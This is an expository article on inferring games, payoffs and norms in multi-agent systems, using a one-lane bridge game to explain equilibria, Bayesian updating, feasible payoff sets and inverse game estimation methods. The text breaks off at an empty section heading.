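# Inferring games, learning payoffs and reproducing norms in multi-agent systems

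## Games, payoffs, norms and feedback: the background

An agent that joins other agents often knows neither what they want nor which rules they follow. A driver in an unfamiliar town and a trading program on its first day at an exchange are both in this position. To act sensibly, the newcomer may need to infer the game, the payoffs and the norms. The game is who takes part, what each of them can do, and what follows from each combination of choices. The payoffs are how much each participant values each outcome. Norms, for now, can mean a group's shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, usually backed by a penalty or a sign of disapproval. Strictly speaking, the payoffs are part of the game, but it is useful to separate them because they can't be observed directly, while the players and their options often can.

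These are easy to confuse. A driver who stops short of a narrow bridge may fear a collision, may be giving way because local custom requires it, or may not have realised that the oncoming car wants to cross too.

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic interaction, usually starts with the players' payoffs, which represent what they want, and predicts what they will do. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) addresses the reverse problem of inferring motives from observed behaviour. Researchers call this an inverse game. It is easier to understand after the forward version, so this section explains the forward version first.

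### The bridge game

A northbound and a southbound driver reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. Each chooses Go or Wait without knowing the other's choice. If both go, they meet in the middle and each gets −6. If only one goes, that driver gets 2. A driver who waits always gets 0. In the table, the northbound driver's number comes first.

| | Southbound driver: Go | Southbound driver: Wait |
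|---|---|---|
| **Northbound driver: Go** | −6, −6 | 2, 0 |
| **Northbound driver: Wait** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

The drivers are the *players*, Go and Wait are their *actions*, and the numbers are their *payoffs*. Together these make a complete game, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) formally defines as a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Economists tend to call that number utility, and people who build learning programs call it reward. It need not be money. If a driver feels bad about holding up a stranger, the payoff already includes that feeling.

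A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. If the southbound driver goes, the northbound driver gets −6 by going and 0 by waiting, and so should wait. If the southbound driver waits, the northbound driver gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting, and so should go. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The bridge game has two equilibria in which neither driver acts randomly. In each, one driver goes and the other waits. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either driver would gain 6 by waiting when both go, and 2 by going when both wait.

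There is a third equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random. If the other driver goes with probability *q*, the expected payoff from going is −6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − 8*q*, and the payoff from waiting is 0. The two are equal when *q* is 1/4, so if each driver goes one time in four, neither can do better by switching. The outcome is poor, since both drivers wait in 9 meetings out of 16, they collide in 1 out of 16, and the average payoff is zero. The 1/4 threshold is still useful as a rule for action, because a driver should go only if the probability that the other will go is below it.

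The payoff table doesn't determine which equilibrium the drivers will play. The total payoff is 2 whichever driver crosses alone, though each cares a good deal about which one it is. A newcomer who knew everyone's payoffs perfectly could still drive onto the bridge at the wrong moment. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raised a related objection to Nash equilibrium in general. Player 1 has reason to play a given part only if they believe Player 2 will play the matching one, which depends on what Player 2 believes about Player 1, so the reasoning is circular.

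A traffic light solves the problem. It shows green at one end and red at the other, with each end equally likely to get the green. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green and will go, so going would give a payoff of −6 and waiting gives 0. A driver who sees green knows that the other will wait, so going gives 2. Each driver's average payoff is 1, and nobody crashes. Roth (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria*, uses a similar game, in which a crash gives each driver −100, to point out that following the light is a best response, so drivers have a reason to follow it beyond obedience.

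This is a *correlated equilibrium*: a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that, when each player privately learns its own part of the combination drawn, playing that part is a best response on the assumption that the others play theirs. In symbols, for every player *i*, every recommended action *a*ᵢ and every alternative *b*ᵢ,

E[*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) | *a*ᵢ] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) | *a*ᵢ],

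where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff, *a*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and the bar means "given that the player has seen this recommendation". Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one, namely the case in which a player's own recommendation carries no news about the others. The reverse does not hold. Two drivers who randomise separately cannot copy the light, since the only way for them never to collide is for one of them never to go.

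A signal may not tell a player exactly what the other player was told. Suppose the light shows green to each end 40 per cent of the time and red to both ends for the remaining 20 per cent, while the bridge clears. A driver who sees red then infers a two-thirds chance (0.4 out of 0.6) that the other has green. That is well above 1/4, so waiting is still right. If the all-red phase instead takes up 80 per cent of the time, with 10 per cent of green for each end, the chance that the other has green drops to one in nine on red. The expected payoff from going is then 2 − 8/9, or about 1.1, if the other driver obeys the light. Obeying is no longer an equilibrium, and a self-interested driver will run the red light.

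In other games a shared signal can raise the total payoff as well as divide it between the players. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Garrido-Merchán calculates that private recommendations can achieve a total of at most 10.5, compared with 9 or 9.33 in the Nash equilibria.

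### Games that carry on

Most interaction lasts longer than one meeting, and what people do now changes the situation they face next. A *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, captures this with a list of six items:

*G* = (*N*, *S*, {*A*ᵢ}, *T*, {*R*ᵢ}, γ).

*N* is the set of players, *S* the set of possible states, and *A*ᵢ the set of actions open to player *i*. The transition rule *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the players' actions. *R*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later payoffs. A player's strategy is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic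 model of a game.

At the bridge, the state might be the length of the queue at each end. Adding time changes the incentives even when the payoff table stays the same. With γ = 0.9, a driver who lets an oncoming car through and then finds the bridge clear gets 0 now and 2 a step later, which is worth 1.8 now. Compared with crossing at once, the driver loses 0.2 by giving way, instead of the 2 lost in the one-shot table. An observer who considered only the one-shot table might easily take giving way for courtesy.

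Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* applied the model to programs that learn by trial and error. The standard model for such programs, the Markov decision process, is a Markov game with one player. It can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behavior, a view Littman calls "solipsistic". This simplification is exact as long as the other agents' policies are fixed. If those agents are learning too, the learner's environment changes, partly in response to what the learner does.

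### Updating beliefs

*Bayesian updating* is the usual account of how an agent should revise its beliefs as evidence comes in. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies each one by the probability of the new observation if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

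Suppose the newcomer is driving north and does not know which direction has priority by local custom, so it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If southbound traffic has priority, southbound drivers go in 80 per cent of meetings; if northbound traffic has it, they go in 20 per cent. The newcomer then sees a southbound driver wait. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of seeing the driver wait gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for southbound priority and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for northbound priority. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 lowers the probability of southbound priority from 0.5 to 0.2. If a second southbound driver waits, it falls to about 0.06.

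After one observation, the chance that the next southbound driver will go is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is above the payoff table's threshold of 1/4, so the newcomer should still wait. After two observations, the chance falls to about 0.235, so the newcomer should go. The expected gain is only about 0.12, and a collision remains quite likely.

The method can only divide belief among the hypotheses on its list. If the real custom is that lorries go first, and that hypothesis isn't on the list, the newcomer will grow more and more confident in a false one. The 80 and 20 per cent must also stay fixed while the newcomer learns, and they may not if southbound drivers have noticed that it is pushy and begun to hang back.

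Aumann showed that Bayesian players will be in a correlated equilibrium if they all start from the same prior and each always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given its own information. They don't have to know what the others are doing or randomize their own actions, because the probabilities describe their uncertainty about one another. This is a good reason to take equilibrium seriously as an assumption about people who know each other's ways, but a weaker one when a stranger has just arrived. A shared prior means that the stranger and the locals would hold the same beliefs if they had seen the same things, but a stranger who has never thought of the lorry rule does not share the locals' prior.

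### Control loops

Inference can explain how a newcomer picks up a custom, but we need to look at feedback to explain why the custom persists or changes. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other.

A *control loop* uses feedback and has four parts: a sensor that measures what is happening, a standard for what should be happening, a comparison that gives the difference between the two (the error), and an action that reduces the error. The cycle then repeats. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) uses the example of a car's cruise control, which measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and opens or closes the throttle when a hill makes the two differ. Fixing the throttle in advance would be open-loop control,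 which does not adjust the action in response to results.

*Negative feedback* corrects deviations. Say the town wants an average wait of 60 seconds at the bridge and measures 90. Each week it adjusts the timing of the light to halve the remaining gap, so the wait falls to 75 seconds, then 67.5, then 63.75. *Positive feedback* amplifies deviations. If ten drivers jump the queue one week, and each one's example produces an average of 1.2 queue-jumpers the week after, there will be 12 the next week and about 62 after ten weeks. Either kind of feedback can have good or bad results. Positive feedback can also spread good manners, and negative feedback can hold a system to a bad standard.

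Correction also doesn't guarantee stability. If the impatient town responds to every gap with two and a half times the change needed, a wait that is 30 seconds too long becomes 45 seconds too short, then 67.5 seconds too long, and the swings keep growing. FBSwiki lists this kind of instability among the drawbacks of feedback, along with sensor noise. For example, a town that measures during one unusual week will try to correct a problem it does not have.

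### Who is doing the inferring

How much a learner can find out, and how much it needs to, depends on where it stands.

An *outside observer* watches the players without taking part. It treats their choices as unknown facts about the world, to which it can assign probabilities. Aumann builds his model from this point of view. The observer can record thousands of crossings at no risk, but it cannot find out how the locals would treat a driver who pushed in unless somebody tries it.

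A *participant* learns while playing. It can experiment, but doing so can reduce its payoff. The newcomer who has seen a single southbound driver wait, and who goes anyway to see how people react, loses 0.56 on average (2 − 8 × 0.32). Others also learn from the participant's actions and may change their behaviour in response. Fu and colleagues consider understanding others' motives especially important for participants, whether they are competing or cooperating.

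An *institution* can change the rules. Suppose the town fines northbound drivers whenever they go. With a fine of 1, a lone northbound crossing is still worth 1, so "northbound goes, southbound waits" remains an equilibrium. With a fine of 3, the same crossing is worth −1, so the northbound driver does better by waiting whatever the southbound driver does, and the only equilibrium left has southbound traffic going first. A barrier across the northbound lane would have the same effect by making the action impossible, which is called *regimentation*. A group at the University of Texas at Austin that works on inverse games gives a robot example in which added incentives lead robots to choose collision-free paths even though these use more battery.

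To choose between those fines, the town has to know roughly what a crossing is worth to a driver, because it needs to predict how drivers will behave under a rule none of them has faced. Past frequencies may be enough for the observer on the hillside if it only wants to predict next week's traffic under this week's rules.

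## What behaviour reveals about payoffs and what it leaves open

The town can infer what a crossing is worth to drivers only from how they drive. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) defines an *inverse game* as a game with the payoffs left out, plus the strategies that an observer has seen the players use. Solving it means finding payoffs that would make those strategies an equilibrium. Usually many different payoffs would, and the *feasible payoff set* contains all of them.

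With two players, let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the first takes action *i*, and *y*ⱼ the probability that the second takes action *j*. Their payoffs are *A*ᵢⱼ and *B*ᵢⱼ. A pair of payoff tables (*A*, *B*) is in the feasible set if

Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ*A*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ ≥ Σⱼ *A*ₖⱼ*y*ⱼ for every action *k* of the first player, and

Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ*B*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ ≥ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*B*ᵢₖ for every action *k* of the second.

The left side is what the player earns on average, and the right side is what the player would earn by always choosing *k*. An average can equal the highest of the values being averaged only if all those values are equal. So all the actions a player uses must earn the same, and no unused action may earn more.

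If the players follow a shared signal, the correlated-equilibrium condition replaces these inequalities. The observer now knows the probability of each combination of actions and tries to infer the payoffs.

### Payoffs that fit any behaviour

If every payoff is zero, both sides of every inequality are zero, so the inequalities hold whatever the players do. A driver whose payoff is always zero has no reason to change course. Goktas and colleagues point out that the same is true of any game with constant payoffs.

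Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number also changes nothing, because it multiplies both sides. Adding an amount that depends only on what the others do changes nothing either. Suppose the northbound driver gets an extra 5 whenever the southbound driver waits. Going then earns 7 instead of 2, and waiting earns 5 instead of 0, so going is still better by 2. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that any other rule that converts a player's payoffs one outcome at a time will alter the Nash equilibria of some game.

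Because each driver's payoffs have their own free scale, behaviour cannot show whether the northbound driver wants to cross more than the southbound driver does. The free constants matter even more to anyone who wants to improve the outcome. If each driver gets the extra 5 when the other waits, perhaps because they enjoy being deferred to, the total payoff is 10 when both wait and 7 when one crosses alone, compared with 0 and 2 under the original payoffs. The drivers would behave identically in both games, but the town should want one driver to cross under the original payoffs and both to wait under the new ones.

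*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that any game can be turned into one whose pure-strategy equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This is done by adding to each player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other players' actions, which leaves everyone's incentives unchanged. An observer who sees only behaviour therefore can't tell whether the players are stuck in a bad equilibrium.

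### The bridge with and without a light

Once the constants are removed, two numbers describe each driver's incentives at the bridge. Let *a* be the gain from going when the other waits, and *b* the loss from going when the other goes. In the original table, *a* is 2 and *b* is 6.

Suppose there is no light and the drivers play the equilibrium in which both choose at random. With *a* and *b* in place of 2 and 6, the northbound driver finds going and waiting equally good when the southbound driver goes with probability

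*q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) = 2/8 = 1/4.

An observer who sees drivers going a quarter of the time can work backwards to *b* = 3*a*, but can't determine *a* or *b* individually. Gains and losses of 1 and 3 fit as well as 200 and 600. Values of −2 and −6 also fit, though they describe drivers who dislike crossing alone and enjoy meeting head-on. The observer needs outside knowledge, namely that people dislike crashing, to rule out the negative values.

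The *q* in that formula is the southbound driver's frequency, while *a* and *b* belong to the northbound driver, so each driver's behaviour reveals the other's payoffs. If the northbound drivers buy expensive cars and their loss from a collision rises from 6 to 18, they still go a quarter of the time in the new random equilibrium, because that frequency keeps the southbound drivers indifferent. The southbound drivers' frequency falls to 2/20, or one in ten. Someone watching the road would conclude that the southbound drivers had become timid, even though nothing about them had changed.

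With the traffic light back, showing green at one end and red at the other, going on green is right if *a* ≥ 0 and waiting on red is right if *b* ≥ 0. An observer who sees perfect obedience learns only that both conditions hold. A driver with a great deal to lose in a crash behaves the same way at this light as one with very little to lose, so their obedience doesn't reveal the size of their payoffs.

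The light with an all-red phase would reveal more. If that phase takes up a share *r* of the time, a driver facing a red light assigns a probability of (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) to the other having green, and waiting is the better choice only if

*b*/*a* ≥ 2*r*/(1 − *r*).

With *r* at 20 per cent, obedience shows that *b* is at least half of *a*. At 80 per cent, it would show that *b* is at least eight times *a*. Drivers for whom *b* is three times *a* will start running the red once *r* passes 60 per cent, so a town could find the ratio by lengthening the all-red phase until drivers stopped obeying, though the longer waits would annoy them.

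Very regular behaviour causes the same problem in other games. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. If an observer only ever sees them hunt the stag, the only constraint on each hunter's payoffs is that switching to hare while the other hunts the stag must not leave that hunter better off. The other payoffs can be anything. In one payoff table that fits, the stag is the best choice whatever the other hunter does, which removes the risk of being let down. Another has equilibria, absent from the original game, in which one hunts the stag and the other the hare. Assuming imperfect rationality can narrow the set of possible payoffs, but *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that they may still be only partly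 identified if the players try too few of their actions.

### Estimating the set from a limited record

So far the observer has known the exact probabilities with which people act, but in practice there is only a record of what they did. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, worked out how long that record must be. Two players with *n* actions each keep playing the same strategies, and a learner sees independent samples of their actions but never any payoffs. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The learner must estimate the whole feasible set to within an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

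The error is the *Hausdorff distance* between the estimated set of payoff tables and the true one. The distance between two tables is the largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a table in either set to the nearest table in the other. It covers both directions because a learner could otherwise get a perfect score by naming every possible table, or by naming a single correct one.

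The estimation procedure is very simple. The learner counts how often each action occurs, treats those frequencies as the true strategies, and returns every payoff table for which those strategies would be an equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues prove that, in the regimes that matter, no method can do substantially better.

But if the players are in an exact equilibrium, sometimes no finite record is enough. Their two-action example carries over to the bridge. Suppose southbound drivers always wait. If northbound drivers always go, *a* can be anything from zero upwards. If they wait one time in a million, they must be indifferent, so *a* is exactly zero. An event that the observer will probably never see shrinks the feasible set from a long interval to a point.

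Barbara and colleagues get round this by assuming that players take every action they use at all with at least some minimum probability π. The number of observations needed is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (*n* + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first term is the number of observations needed to see every action at least once. If an action has a probability of 1 per cent, about 300 observations give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The second term is the number of observations needed to measure the frequencies accurately, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

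In an *approximate* equilibrium, players may be passing up a gain, but one no larger than α. No minimum probability is necessary here, and for small ε the number of observations is of the order of

(*n* + log(1/δ))/(ε²α).

The tolerance α makes the problem solvable because it lets the observer ignore very rare actions. A northbound driver who needlessly waits with probability π loses π*a* on average, so the observer can conclude only that *a* ≤ α/π. If π is tiny, this limit is higher than any payoff the game allows, so the observer learns the same thing about *a* whether the driver never waits or waits one time in a million.

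The difficult cases are now actions whose probability is close to α. With α = 0.1, *a* can be as high as 2 if drivers wait 5 per cent of the time, which is the largest value possible when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If they wait 5.5 per cent of the time, the limit is about 1.8. With α = 0.01, the limit falls by the same amount when the waiting frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.55 per cent. Telling those two frequencies apart takes roughly ten times as many observations, which is why α appears in the denominator.

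Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, have the same rates as general games for both exact and approximate equilibria, even though there is only one payoff table to find. Only the proofs differ, because in a zero-sum game that single table has to satisfy both players' conditions at once.

More data lets us estimate the feasible set more precisely but doesn't make the set smaller. Even with a perfect record of the bridge, every point on the line *b* = 3*a* would remain feasible. The results also assume that the players' strategies stay fixed, so they don't cover players who are still learning the game.

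### Many players and an unknown structure

With more players, even writing down the payoffs becomes difficult. Twenty drivers with two actions each can produce just over a million combinations, and each driver has a payoff for every combination. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) therefore studies *succinct* games, in which a few parameters generate all the payoffs. In a graphical game, for example, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours in a network. Specifying the payoffs of a driver with three neighbours then takes 16 numbers instead of about a million.

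Kuleshov and Schrijvers require a player's payoff to be a sum of values attached to simple events, such as "four cars are using this road". The equilibrium conditions then become linear inequalities in those values, which linear programming can solve. They require the values to add up to 1, which rules out the all-zero answer. The method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, provided one can quickly compute how likely the other players are to bring about each event. They show that this is possible in graphical games, in congestion games, where players compete for shared resources such as roads, and in scheduling games, where players queue jobs on machines. It is also possible in games built out of smaller games between pairs or groups, and in games about sharing the cost of facilities or networks.

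This inverse problem is easy, although computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even for two players. The equilibrium conditions multiply the players' probabilities by one another and by the payoffs. Someone computing an equilibrium doesn't know the probabilities, so the conditions contain products of unknowns. In the inverse problem the probabilities are data, so the conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs.

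All this assumes that the observer knows who affects whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that the problem is NP-hard if the observer must also infer the network, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions such as "P is true" or "Q is false". Solving it means satisfying at least one condition in every clause without contradiction. Each clause becomes a game in which one of three players is linked to a dummy player, and the observer doesn't know which. Choosing the link corresponds to choosing which condition to satisfy. A player's payoffs are the same in every game, so no player can be linked both in a game where they represent "true" and in one where they represent "false". A consistent choice of links would therefore solve the puzzle.

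Each game in this construction has only three candidate networks, but 40 games have about 10¹⁹ combinations. This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and an observer with only a handful of plausible networks can try them all. Even with unlimited computing power, though, behaviour may not reveal the true network. *Graphical Games and Decomposition* (2020) points out that games with the same incentives can have quite different networks. If a driver enjoys hearing that someone at another bridge had to wait, that adds a link between the two without affecting what either of them does. Behaviour can identify at most the smallest network that would account for the incentives, which the same paper shows always exists.

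### Is it worth doing at all?

If the goal is to find out what people really want, a method that always accepts "nobody wants anything" as an explanation hasn't explained much. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which studies single agents, distinguishes this goal from imitation, where the inferred payoffs can be wrong as long as they lead to the right behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the more general point that ambiguity does no harm if every payoff function that fits would lead to the same final result.

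The feasible set can also be empty once the observer rules out trivial payoffs. Suppose a driver obeys the light when the all-red phase takes up 80 per cent of the time but runs it when the phase takes up 20 per cent, while everyone else obeys. The first choice requires *b* to be at least 8*a*, and the second requires it to be at most half of *a*. No positive payoffs satisfy both, so either the driver isn't choosing as the theory assumes or the observer has the game wrong.

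Some forecasts for the bridge hold across the whole feasible set, given that drivers like to cross and dislike crashing. Suppose there is no light and drivers keep playing the random equilibrium. If a new bypass halves the gain from crossing for everyone, the frequency of going becomes (*a*/2)/(*a*/2 + 3*a*), which is 1/7 whatever *a* is. The effect of a fixed fine, however, depends on the scale of *a*, which is unknown. With a fine of 1 on northbound drivers who go, the southbound frequency becomes (*a* − 1)/(4*a*), which is 1/8 if *a* is 2 and nearly 1/4 if *a* is 20. If *a* is 0.5, northbound drivers stop going altogether and southbound drivers always go. All three values of *a* fit the original record perfectly. A trial of the fine would distinguish them, since a fall in the southbound frequency to 1/8, for example, would mean that *a* is 2.

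Every payoff that fits drivers' behaviour at the traffic light implies that they will go on obeying it, but these payoffs give very different forecasts for what happens if the light breaks. If drivers then fall back on the random equilibrium, they will go with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), and years of perfect obedience are consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

One response is to predict behaviour directly, without first inferring the payoffs. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) does this using *regret*, the most that a player could gain by deviating. It assumes that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and distance, and looks for predictions whose regret, under every possible set of weights, is no higher than that of the real behaviour. If players prefer low regret, they have no reason to prefer their actual behaviour to the predicted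 one, whatever the true weights are. For prediction, this answers much of the sceptic's complaint, though it still depends on having listed the right features.

Another response is to report a range. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, consider what happens when a designer changes the rules of an auction or a school-admissions system. A single forecast requires that people are in equilibrium before and after the change, that only one set of preferences fits the data, and that the new game has only one equilibrium. These assumptions rarely hold exactly, so their method searches for the best and worst outcomes that remain possible when the assumptions hold only approximately. In their tests, some forecasts were much more robust than others. The range can be too wide to be useful, as *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using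 Locally Robust Refinement* (2019) warns.

Past behaviour is sometimes enough to predict a policy's effect. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) gives conditions under which extrapolating from existing data produces the same answer as a full equilibrium model. The policy must change only publicly observed parts of the payoffs, and only to values that already occur in the data. If there are several equilibria, the way players settle on one must also stay the same wherever the policy leaves the possible equilibria unchanged. A town with records from similar bridges with fines of 0, 1 and 2 could forecast the effect of a new fine of 1, but for a fine of 10 it could at best get bounds on the effect.

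Canen and Song tested this on the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field until 2014. Ciliberto and Tamer had earlier estimated a set of feasible payoffs and reported the maximum probability that each airline would enter a route after repeal. Canen and Song's simpler method used only data from before the repeal and predicted the later entry decisions of Southwest and United well. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and two airlines.

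Their conditions exclude policies that change who is playing or what they can do, such as a barrier across the northbound lane. The town can still predict the barrier's effect from the feasible set alone, without knowing what a crossing is worth, because a southbound driver with nobody coming the other way will cross for any positive *a*.

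## Choosing among the payoffs that fit, with imperfectly rational players

A town can forecast the effect of a barrier using the whole feasible set of payoffs, but it usually needs a single estimate to set a fine. Observed behaviour isn't enough to determine one, so the town has to add an assumption. The available methods differ mainly in this assumption.

### Maximum entropy

Waugh and colleagues require that a prediction have no more regret than the real behaviour, whatever the players' weights, and they turned this rule into a list of linear conditions. For each *deviation*, such as "wait whenever the light is green", the observer works out how the player's features would change on average if the player adopted it. At the bridge, the features could be crossing alone and meeting head-on. If the light shows green to each end half the time, a driver who always waited on green would lose an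 average of half a solo crossing per encounter, which gives the pair (−1/2, 0). A driver who always went on red would add an average of half a head-on meeting, which gives (0, 1/2).

A prediction qualifies if each of its own pairs is a weighted average of the observed pairs:

*r*_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η_fg *r*_g(σ̃), with every η_fg ≥ 0 and Σ_g η_fg = 1.

Here σ̃ is the observed distribution over combinations of actions, σ̂ is the predicted one, *r*_f is the average change in features from deviation *f*, and η_fg are the averaging weights. An average of gains can't exceed the largest gain, which is the regret. Predicted regret therefore can't exceed observed regret, however much players care about each feature. The predicted distributions that meet this condition form the *inverse correlated equilibrium* set.

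With this light and these two features, only one distribution passes, namely the light itself. Larger games leave much more room. Twenty drivers with two actions each have 40 such deviations, and two features then give 80 equations for just over a million probabilities. Among all the distributions that pass, Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy:

maximise −Σₐ σ̂(*a*) log σ̂(*a*).

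Entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly, so this rule adds no pattern that the conditions don't require. The rule is a way of hedging and doesn't assume that people behave randomly. Log loss penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens. The maximum-entropy choice has the smallest worst-case log loss across all the behaviours that meet the conditions.

In the resulting forecast, a combination of actions becomes exponentially less likely the more the players would gain by deviating from it. An observer can read the formula's weights on the features as payoffs, but each deviation has its own set of weights, so the method is better for forecasting than for finding out what drivers want. It can also forecast a new game with the same features, if behaviour that had low regret in the old game would have low regret in the new one. Waugh and colleagues tried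 the method on a synthetic routing game and on hotel chains' decisions to enter markets in Texas.

### The middle of the feasible set

Someone who wants the payoffs themselves could pick the most central ones. If payoffs are weighted sums of known features, the feasible weights form a cone, because multiplying them all by a positive number changes nothing. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, choose the cone's *incenter*, the direction that makes the largest possible angle with the nearest edge:

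maximise over θ in *C* the smallest angle between θ and any θ′ outside the interior of *C*,

where θ is the list of weights and *C* is the cone. Each observed equilibrium supplies some of the cone's flat sides, and a small error in the observation tilts them. The incenter is as far as possible from every side, so it takes the largest tilt to make it infeasible. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a local solution is also the best one overall.

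Choosing the middle of the cone protects the estimate from errors in the data, but there is no reason for the true payoffs to be there. In the bridge example, obedience to a simple light requires only that *a*, the gain from crossing alone, and *b*, the loss from meeting head-on, aren't negative. The cone is therefore a quarter of the plane, and its middle is *b* = *a*. An all-red phase 20 per cent of the time adds the condition that *b* is at least half of *a*, which moves the middle to about *b* = 1.6*a*. The true value of *b* is 3*a*. If the light broke and drivers fell back on the random equilibrium, they would go 25 per cent of the time, but the two estimates give forecasts of 50 and 38 per cent.

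Cui and colleagues tested their method on simulated games. For a game in which two firms compete on price, they randomly drew 50 sets of parameters and, for each set, gave every method 500 exact equilibria under varying economic conditions. With the parameters normalised, the best version of the incenter method had an average error of 0.663, against 0.979 for the best rival. For a game in which three firms choose quantities, the errors were 0.562 and 1.089. If normalising means scaling to length 1, as it usually does, 0.663 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between the estimated and true parameters, which is large after 500 noiseless observations.

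The best version also relies on an extra assumption, monotonicity, which in its strict form means that the game has at most one equilibrium. The plain incenter also beat the rivals, but by a smaller margin. On a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 road links, both versions clearly beat a random choice of parameters, which was the only comparison because the rival methods could not handle a problem of that size.

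If players make small mistakes, there may be no payoffs that fit exactly. Cui and colleagues then replace the strict conditions with a penalty for violating them, so the method still returns an answer.

### A contest between payoffs and deviations

Goktas and colleagues write the inverse game as a contest:

min over θ, max over *y*, of Σᵢ [*u*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ; θ) − *u*ᵢ(*x*; θ)].

Let *x* be the observed strategies and *y*ᵢ a strategy player *i* might switch to. The problem is to choose payoff parameters θ that minimise the largest total gain the players could get by switching. If that gain is zero, *x* is an equilibrium under θ. For a large class of games, including all those with finitely many actions and payoffs linear in θ, a simple procedure solves this problem by adjusting θ and *y* in small steps. Reducing the remaining gain to ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

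The only added assumption is a formula for the payoffs with unknown parameters θ. If several values of θ fit, they all solve the problem, and which one the procedure returns may depend on where it started. Whether that value is the right one depends on the game. Goktas and colleagues ran 500 simulated instances of each of five economic games. Three are Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets trade with sellers, and two model competition between two firms.

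| Game | Unknown parameters | True parameters recovered | Average gain left from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, linear buyers | budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Market, linear buyers | budgets and preferences | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Market, Leontief buyers | budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Market, Leontief buyers | budgets and preferences | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Market, Cobb–Douglas buyers | budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
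| Market, Cobb–Douglas buyers | budgets and preferences | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Firms choosing quantities | firms' payoffs | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Firms choosing prices | firms' payoffs | 78% | 0.0011 |

Linear buyers treat goods as substitutes. When their preferences were unknown, the method found payoffs that explained their behaviour almost perfectly, but these matched the true payoffs only 12 per cent of the time. Cobb–Douglas buyers spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, so their spending directly reveals their preferences. Leontief buyers want goods in fixed proportions, so their payoffs have kinks, which make it harder to apply a method that follows slopes.

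Goktas and colleagues also extended the method to cases where the observer sees only samples or summaries of play, and used it to forecast hourly electricity prices in Spain. Its forecasts had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series. As they describe the test, though, the training data ended in December 2018 but the test period began in January 2018, so a year of data appears in both. Nobody knows the true preferences of Spanish electricity buyers, so we can't confirm from accurate price forecasts that the inferred preferences are right.

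### What mistakes reveal

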